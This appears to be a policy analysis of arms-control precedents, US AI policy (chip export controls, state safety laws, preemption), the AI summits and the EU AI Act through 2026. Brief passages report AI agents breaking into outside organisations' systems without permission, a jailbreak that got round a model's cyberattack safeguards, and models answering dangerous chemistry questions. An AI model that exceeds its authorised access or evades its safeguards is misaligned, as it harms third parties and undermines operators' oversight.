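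Oil tankers are a clearer example of punishment leading to compliance. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and for more than twenty years tanker crews widely ignored them. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the water that crews pump overboard. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Nearly all owners installed the tanks, though they were expensive. Better detection also explains part of this compliance, because an inspector can see a tank in port but not a discharge in mid-ocean.

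### Biological weapons and the ozone layer

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but does not provide for routine inspections. The United States had renounced these weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the programme, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

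The convention took effect in 1975, fourteen years before the defection. With a delay that long, restraint in the repeated game would require a discount factor of about 0.95, with one period a year. Governments later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheats and might expose companies' secrets and American research on defences against biological attack.

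The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths, at a cost of about $21 billion. If the United States had cut CFCs alone, the estimated benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, so the American government had little temptation to cheat. The largest American producer, DuPont, had come to support international limits and expected to sell substitutes.

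Downs and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol as a shallow treaty because most of the reductions came before countries ratified it. This is a fair description of the early cuts, but governments later agreed a complete phase-out, backed by restrictions on trade with countries outside the protocol and money to help poorer countries comply.

CFCs are also easier to detect from a distance than biological weapons. In 2018 scientists reported from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Air samples would not have shown what Biopreparat was making unless something leaked.

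### Conditions for agreement

No single condition explains every agreement, and each has at least one awkward exception.

| Condition | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Each side can detect cheating in time | Naval limits of 1922, which spies could check in the dockyards | Biological Weapons Convention, which governments signed without a way to check it |
| Inspectors would learn little else | INF Treaty, with a sensor at one factory | Chemical Weapons Convention, with inspections across a large commercial industry |
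| The rivals are roughly equal | Missile limits of 1972 | Naval limits of 1922, under which Japan accepted three-fifths of the American battleship tonnage |
| The limit costs little | Outer Space Treaty | INF Treaty, under which the superpowers destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles |
| Cheating brings a penalty | Ballast tanks on oil tankers | Early CFC cuts, which most countries made before they had to |
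| The rivals are on good terms | Nuclear cuts of 1991, as the Cold War was ending | Test ban of 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis |

Good relations seem the least necessary of these conditions. A broad War on the Rocks review of past agreements found that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones. Uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can even lead adversaries to make agreements, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). Gorbachev's rise before the INF Treaty fits this idea.

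Governments also usually want the right to leave a treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed treaties on weapons and the environment and found that they mainly set rules for members that want to leave early. None stated the conditions under which the whole treaty should end. A right to leave makes signing less risky, but it also makes it easier for a state to withdraw and build what the treaty bans, as the dispute over North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows.

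Penalties work only if somebody is willing to impose them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The end of the INF Treaty offers some support for this argument. The United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile in 2014 but did not leave the treaty until August 2019. By then, according to American officials, Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile.

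## United States: which AI proposals became policy, 2022–2026

Between 2022 and 2026 the US federal government subsidised AI capacity at home and restricted the chips that China could buy, but Congress passed no law requiring developers to make their most powerful models safe. A few states imposed safety duties of their own, and some members of Congress want federal law to override them, which is known as preemption. By early December 2026 the main proposals had reached these steps of traction:

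| Kind of proposal | Measure | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| Building capacity | CHIPS and Science Act, 2022 | Adopted |
| | AI Action Plan and Genesis Mission, 2025 | Adopted by the president |
| Denying rivals | Chip export controls since 2022 | Enforced, with gaps and reversals |
| | Rule on rented computing, November 2026 | Adopted |
| | Three chip bills for the annual defence bill | Negotiated |
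| Duties on developers | California's SB 1047, 2024 | Passed by legislators, then vetoed |
| | Safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Adopted |
| | Utah's HB 286, 2026 | Negotiated, then failed |
| | White House Accord, September 2026 | Adopted, but voluntary |
| Preemption | Ten-year freeze on state AI laws, 2025 | Negotiated, then failed |
| | FRONTIER Act, which also sets federal duties | Negotiated |

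### Building capacity

Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in the summer of 2022 with votes from both parties. It offered $39 billion in grants for chip factories in the United States, plus a 25 per cent tax credit. Taiwan made nearly all of the most advanced chips, and a Chinese blockade could have stopped the supply. Companies that took grants had to promise not to expand advanced production in China for ten years, so the Act also helped to slow China's progress in chipmaking.

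President Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, attacked the Act but built on it. In August 2025 his administration converted unpaid grants to the chipmaker Intel into a government stake of about 10 per cent. Its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, listed more than 90 steps for federal agencies, including faster permits for data centres and exports of complete American AI systems to allies. Under the plan, agencies were also to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at the time, for national security risks and explore ways of tracking exported chips. Safety researchers had proposed similar measures, and the administration presented them as part of winning the AI race.

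In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which combines the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one system for AI-assisted research. In the order, he compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The government owned that project's atomic plants, but private companies train the leading AI models.

These programmes show that two administrations treated AI as strategic. The programmes required little of any company, so they show almost nothing about which limits either administration would accept.

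### Chip controls and rented computing

Export controls cost American firms money, but on 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The aim was to stop China using them to modernise its military, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The first rules covered chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold China versions with slower links. In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed criterion with a measure of computing power per unit of chip area. It also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to catch sales through middlemen.

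Chinese companies could still rent American AI chips that they could not buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). BIS had advised that selling computing time was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

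In his last week in office, President Biden issued the AI Diffusion Rule to control the flow of chips worldwide. The rule would also have required a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). Weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned. The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

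On 16 November 2026 BIS rescinded it and issued a narrower rule on rented computing. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that they know will give companies based in China, or in about twenty other countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For Nvidia's H100 chip the sum is:

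1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750. The largest training clusters have more than 100,000 chips, so the rule allows small projects but not frontier model training. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

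BIS now claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals. Its announcement of the new rule said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

### Permission to sell the H200

Trump's policy on selling chips to China changed several times. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within American export limits, and in July it reversed that decision. In September it extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on the list. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Cassidy Levy Kent, 2025) reports that the administration suspended this rule for a year in November, after trade talks with China. In December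 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified* (2026) explains that, under a January 2026 rule, BIS would consider each application to export the H200 to China on its merits instead of presuming refusal. Sellers had to certify that American customers had enough chips, and a third party had to test the chips in the United States before export. Trump also put a 25 per cent tariff on imported AI chips meant for customers abroad. Because the chips came from Taiwan and had to enter the United States for testing, the government could tax them on their way to China.

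By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The approvals included 225,000 chips for Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. The two chipmakers had not shipped any of these orders by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending the H200 to China.

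Many members of Congress opposed these sales. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, championed the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support, and that negotiators removed it from the annual defence bill. The bill did include limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and supercomputing, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026). Supporters defended both measures as ways to slow China, but the one Congress dropped would have interfered with Nvidia's sales.

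Congress may now adopt three stronger measures. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to be trackable. The Match Act would require officials to negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking equipment to China and then to impose American controls on foreign suppliers. Negotiators softened the bill slightly, so that companies such as the Dutch firm ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

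On 3 December 2026, according to Eastland, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the three bills in the defence bill, which both chambers still had to pass. Pressure for the bills had grown in November, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with a woman whom American intelligence reportedly identified as a Chinese spy. Beijing rejects the claim, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Huang resigned, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its board.

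### An export order for a model

In June 2026 the government applied export controls to AI models themselves. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

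The government did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had seen the technique find only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and could also be found by other public models. The company supported letting the government block unsafe models, but under a law with a clear and fair process.

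The order treated the models as a strategic asset, much as earlier rules had treated chips. It applied only to foreigners, although an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. But officials may just have used the law that was available. According to Just Security, the likely basis was a 2018 export control act, under which the Commerce Department had sent private letters restricting chip exports to China. An essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, while Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

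Retaliation is another possible motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But according to DW, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so its concern probably extended beyond Anthropic.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal officials test its future frontier models before release. Trump had signed an executive order at the start of June that invited developers to do this voluntarily. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that the order rejected compulsory licensing of models, and argues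 that the government is starting to treat AI companies as strategic infrastructure without owning them. Officials had refused to require permission for every model release, but they were willing to withhold it from a particular company when they saw a security threat.

### Safety duties in the states

In October 2023 Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the largest AI models share their safety test results with the federal government. Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

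California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it that September, arguing that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything dangerous.

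A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill also by Scott Wiener. Large developers must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. They do not have to hire auditors or be able to shut a model down. Several of the largest companies already published safety plans, so the law mostly made an existing practice compulsory, and Anthropic endorsed it. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has adopted a frontier safety law too.

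In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed comparable rules in HB 286. The bill would have required developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety plan and, if minors were likely to use their chatbots, a child protection plan. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill did not pass the senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, and he plans to bring the bill back.

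### Who may regulate

Technology companies want one national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads an industry association, argues that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses and may lead some services to leave a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia replies that states have acted because Congress has not.

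In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Many technology companies supported the freeze. Governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The vote overstates the opposition, because several senators had supported some version of the freeze until a compromise collapsed the night before. In December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

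Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, then tried to combine preemption with federal safety duties. Their draft bill, published in June 2026, would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Large developers would have had to explain publicly how they managed "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. They would have faced fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the block on state laws.

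Their FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing their own audit, transparency and reporting rules, although they could still protect minors. In November Trahan published an outline that would leave stricter state laws in force, but Obernolte had not agreed to the change.

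### The agent incidents and the White House Accord

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into outside organisations' systems without permission. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. The incidents gave supporters of safety proposals a vivid example of a model exceeding its instructions. As focusing events, they were less sudden than an oil spill, because the public learned of some of them only months later.

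On 29 September Trump signed a "White House Accord" with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry's "self-policing", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Some of these executives were already calling for slower development, so they agreed to less than they had said was necessary.

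### The midterms and the new Congress

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January. They took at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. In an NBC News exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for the House. But the topic ranked last of five issues, behind corruption at 90 per cent and the cost of living at 89 per cent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026).

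Voters directed most of their anger about AI at data centres. Large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having one in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centres.

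That article also describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, who gave their reasons in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28 per cent of answers, quality of life in 15 per cent and utility bills in 10 per cent, while 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry. Opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics, though this does not prove that data centres changed anyone's vote.

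Politicians responded mainly to these local complaints. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, recounts that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development" but announced a halt to new data centre permits before the election. Abbott still lost the election. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres.

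Safety legislation has not advanced as far, although 64 per cent of Americans told an AP-NORC poll in September that AI was developing "too fast". Members of Congress have proposed safety standards, continuous outside evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most fields. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. But lawmakers disagree about preemption, and some incoming Democratic committee leaders oppose a special AI committee that would take work from their own. None of the three speakers at the December debate on preemption, including Schruers and Fiefia, expected a comprehensive law within a year.

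### Explaining the pattern

If leaders cared about AI mainly for its effect on national power, presidents of both parties would build up American capacity, keep it from China and resist rules that would slow American companies. Biden and Trump both did the first two, and Trump has done the third. Party is a weaker explanation, because a Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047, a Republican White House helped stop a Republican's bill in Utah, and senators of both parties voted down the freeze on state AI laws. Party does help explain why Trump cancelled Biden's reporting order and why safety bills have better prospects in the new Congress.

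Public anger came too late to explain most of these decisions. The chip controls began in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and California passed SB 53 more than a year before the midterms. Anger has clearly affected data centres, which people can see and expect to pay for.

Lobbying explains details of these policies that national impact does not. Companies fought SB 1047, and the law that replaced it left out the duties they disliked most. But they failed to win preemption in 2025, when governors and child-safety groups organised against them. Nvidia had an easier task with the Gain AI Act, because it had White House support and needed to persuade only a few negotiators working in private.

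The reversals on chip sales are the hardest to reconcile with national impact, because a government that thinks chips will decide a contest with China should not approve 880,000 of them for Chinese buyers. Supporters of the sales answer that exports serve the national interest too. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman writes that he voted in 1998 for strict controls on satellite exports, which led foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. He fears that chip controls will have the same effect, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

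His argument is reasonable, though Huawei's growth does not prove it. Chinese buyers were turning to Huawei even as Washington was approving H200 sales, so American refusals to sell cannot be the only cause. Ding and Dafoe saw the same dilemma in controls on chipmaking equipment. If national impact can justify either selling or refusing to sell, we cannot use it to predict which a government will choose.

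The timing of the decisions suggests other causes. Nothing on the public record shows that American officials thought China less of a threat in December 2025 than in April. Between those dates, Huang spent months lobbying a president he had befriended, and the two governments negotiated over trade. The tariff on the H200 also gave the US government a financial interest in the sales. Lobbying and trade bargaining therefore explain the decision to allow the sales better than a strategic reason does, though private memoranda may yet reveal one.

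Lobbying also helps explain why Congress is now close to reversing it. Support for controls was strong before the scandal over Huang. In January, a House committee had approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). By December, Nvidia had lost much of its ability to block the bills. The scandal and the Democrats' victory came within days of each other, so it is hard to say which contributed more to that loss.

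National security concerns still limited what lobbying could achieve. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, and his administration never approved their sale, despite its reversals on chip exports. Nvidia won permission to sell China only chips at least a generation behind its best.

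## The AI summits and Europe: from safety to competitiveness, 2023–2026

Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026. The first, at Bletchley Park in England, dealt with the dangers of the most powerful models. By the fourth, in New Delhi, the main subject was spreading AI's benefits, and the declaration did not contain the words "safety" or "risk". None of the four declarations was binding. The European Union passed a binding AI law in 2024 but postponed a large part of it two years later, under pressure from companies that feared falling behind.

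| Summit | Endorsed by | United States, Britain and China | Words from the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | All three | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | United States and Britain | "inter-related goals" |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | China only | "Making innovation in AI thrive" |
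| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | All three | "voluntary and non-binding" |

### How the subject changed

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the United States and China both agreed that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident. The governments' concerns included models that do not follow human intentions. But they only "resolved" to cooperate and "encouraged" companies to be open about how they manage the dangers. The next day, a smaller group of governments, without China, met ten companies to discuss safety testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Britain also launched an AI Safety Institute and commissioned a scientific report on the risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

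The nearest thing to a limit on developers came out of the Seoul summit, where sixteen companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks, set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep it below those thresholds. The leaders only "noted" these promises in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), and no government enforces them. Safety already shared the agenda with innovation and inclusivity, which the leaders described together as "inter-related goals".

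The change began before President Trump returned to office. At the Seoul summit, almost six months before he won the election, leaders were already looking forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France. The French government wanted to attract investment, and President Emmanuel Macron announced commitments of more than €109 billion. The Paris summit drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Bletchley had been limited to 100 people, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. With more countries taking part, a smaller share of them had an advanced AI company of their own to worry about.

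The Paris statement's priorities included access to AI for poorer countries, jobs, energy use and preventing a few companies from dominating the market, according to the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, in *The Paris AI Summit*, welcomed the turn from existential threats to human rights and the future of work. Competitiveness was not the statement's main subject, but it was more prominent in the speeches. US Vice President JD Vance began by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

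India took the series further in the same direction. It opened the New Delhi summit to 300,000 people, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) calls it more of a trade show than a policy conference. In the declaration's section on "secure and trusted" AI, governments endorsed voluntary measures led by industry (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). By a later count in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 91 countries and organisations had backed the declaration.

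### The two refusals in Paris

The British government's reasons for refusing to sign the statement in Paris are not entirely convincing. It said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security. Baroness Twycross, a minister, repeated this explanation five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC that it was hard to identify what in the text the government disagreed with.

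Critics suspected that Britain was following the United States when it refused to sign the Paris statement. Trump had just announced tariffs on imported steel, and Britain wanted to stay on good terms with him. A Downing Street spokesperson denied the connection, saying "This isn't about the US", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* instead attributes the refusal to the government's hopes that AI would bring economic growth. Those hopes might explain why Britain kept delaying its own AI bill, but signing the statement would have cost British companies nothing.

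A year later Britain and the United States both signed the New Delhi declaration, which covers national security even less than the Paris statement did and does not mention global governance. Britain's official reason for refusing to sign in Paris therefore cannot be the whole explanation. A wish to stay close to Washington fits both decisions better.

The United States gave no official reason at the time, as Reuters and the Law Gazette reported. CSIS heard that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateral institutions, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vance's speech is the best public evidence of the administration's thinking. He warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

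The wording of the two texts supports CSIS's account. In Paris, governments reaffirmed their commitment to a new scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI at the United Nations. The New Delhi declaration mentions neither, and refers to "respecting national sovereignty". Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The United States could still sign because the declaration created no international authority and made every programme voluntary.

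### What the renamed safety institutes do

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. The institute's original remit had ranged from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. The government said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and leave out bias and freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

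In the same announcement, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the institute's work "won't change". That was largely true of its work on extreme harms, but not of its work on social harms. Ten days later the government told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). In July 2025 the institute announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend, which is a strong sign that it had not given up on loss of control.

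The American institute, set up to examine American models, changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would still test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with developers. But according to the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, it would also assess rival countries' AI systems and defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

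Observers disagreed about how much this change mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from managing long-term risks towards speed and global competition.

Events since then support parts of both views. In 2026 the centre was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump had ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the centre published ten voluntary practices that autumn for developers whose agents bypass their operators' controls. The centre also worked with the company Scale AI on a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could have harmless or dangerous uses. FedScoop's *Scale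 publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models often identified a question as potentially dangerous but still answered it.

However, the centre has only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It hired a director in April 2026 but dismissed them within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. It stopped publishing its safety reports on particular AI systems, and Congress began asking why in August. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, which carries an Associated Press investigation, reports that the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that findings that embarrass the industry will be suppressed. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

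### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is better evidence of what governments will accept than the summits are, because companies that break it can face fines. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. It also sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, and for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT.

National interest affected the Act before it became law. In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had a promising developer in Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The compromise that followed places the strictest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", who must test the models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes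 systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold no European model was known to have crossed at the time.

Critics argue that the Act makes Europe less competitive. Compliance costs burden small companies most, and Europe's AI companies are much smaller than their American rivals. If developers delay their products in Europe because of legal uncertainty, other European businesses will adopt AI later. In a 2024 report for the Commission, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, noted that only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European and partly blamed regulation.

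But the Act cannot have caused a gap that existed before it applied. Draghi also blamed expensive energy, a shortage of risk capital and a fragmented European market, and postponing the Act would fix none of these. The argument is stronger as a warning about the Act's future effects than as an explanation of why Europe fell behind.

By the time of the Paris summit, Europe seemed to be having "second thoughts" about its strict rules, in the words of Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025). Macron defended the need for rules but wanted less red tape. More than 60 companies and investors had pledged €150 billion for European AI under the name AI Champions, and von der Leyen promised to add €50 billion. In July 2025, AI Champions published a letter from the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus and ASML, asking for a two-year pause in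 the obligations for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused at first, but that November it proposed delaying the obligations for high-risk systems.

The amendment became law in July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. It postpones the duties for uses such as hiring and lending until December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices until August 2028. Officials mainly justified the delay by saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. That was true, but the standards were already late in July 2025, when the Commission ruled out a pause. Pressure from companies and from Washington probably led the Commission to change its position.

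The companies got only half of what they had asked for. The duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

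The two sets of duties fall on different companies, which may be why governments treated them differently. High-risk duties affect manufacturers, banks and employers across Europe. The strictest duties on general-purpose models affect only a few developers, most of them American. Keeping those duties did little damage to European industry, with Mistral the main exception. They were also easier to keep because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral had already signed a code of practice explaining how to comply, although Meta had refused. The Commission has not yet shown that it would force a leading American model off the market and risk retaliation from Trump.

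### What countries without frontier developers want

Most countries at the later summits have no company that trains frontier models. They could support strict limits with little harm to their own industries, but their governments mostly ask for access to AI. Brookings attributes this to a fear that costs, regulations or systems designed for other countries will exclude them. The New Delhi declaration includes a voluntary charter on access to basic AI resources, which does not commit any country to supply chips.

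Governments that say they want "sovereign" AI usually want more control over the AI they use. Brookings considers it unrealistic for most countries to make everything themselves, from chips to applications. It recommends that they use several suppliers and concentrate on their national strengths. India, for example, is using its existing digital public services to make AI available in 22 languages.

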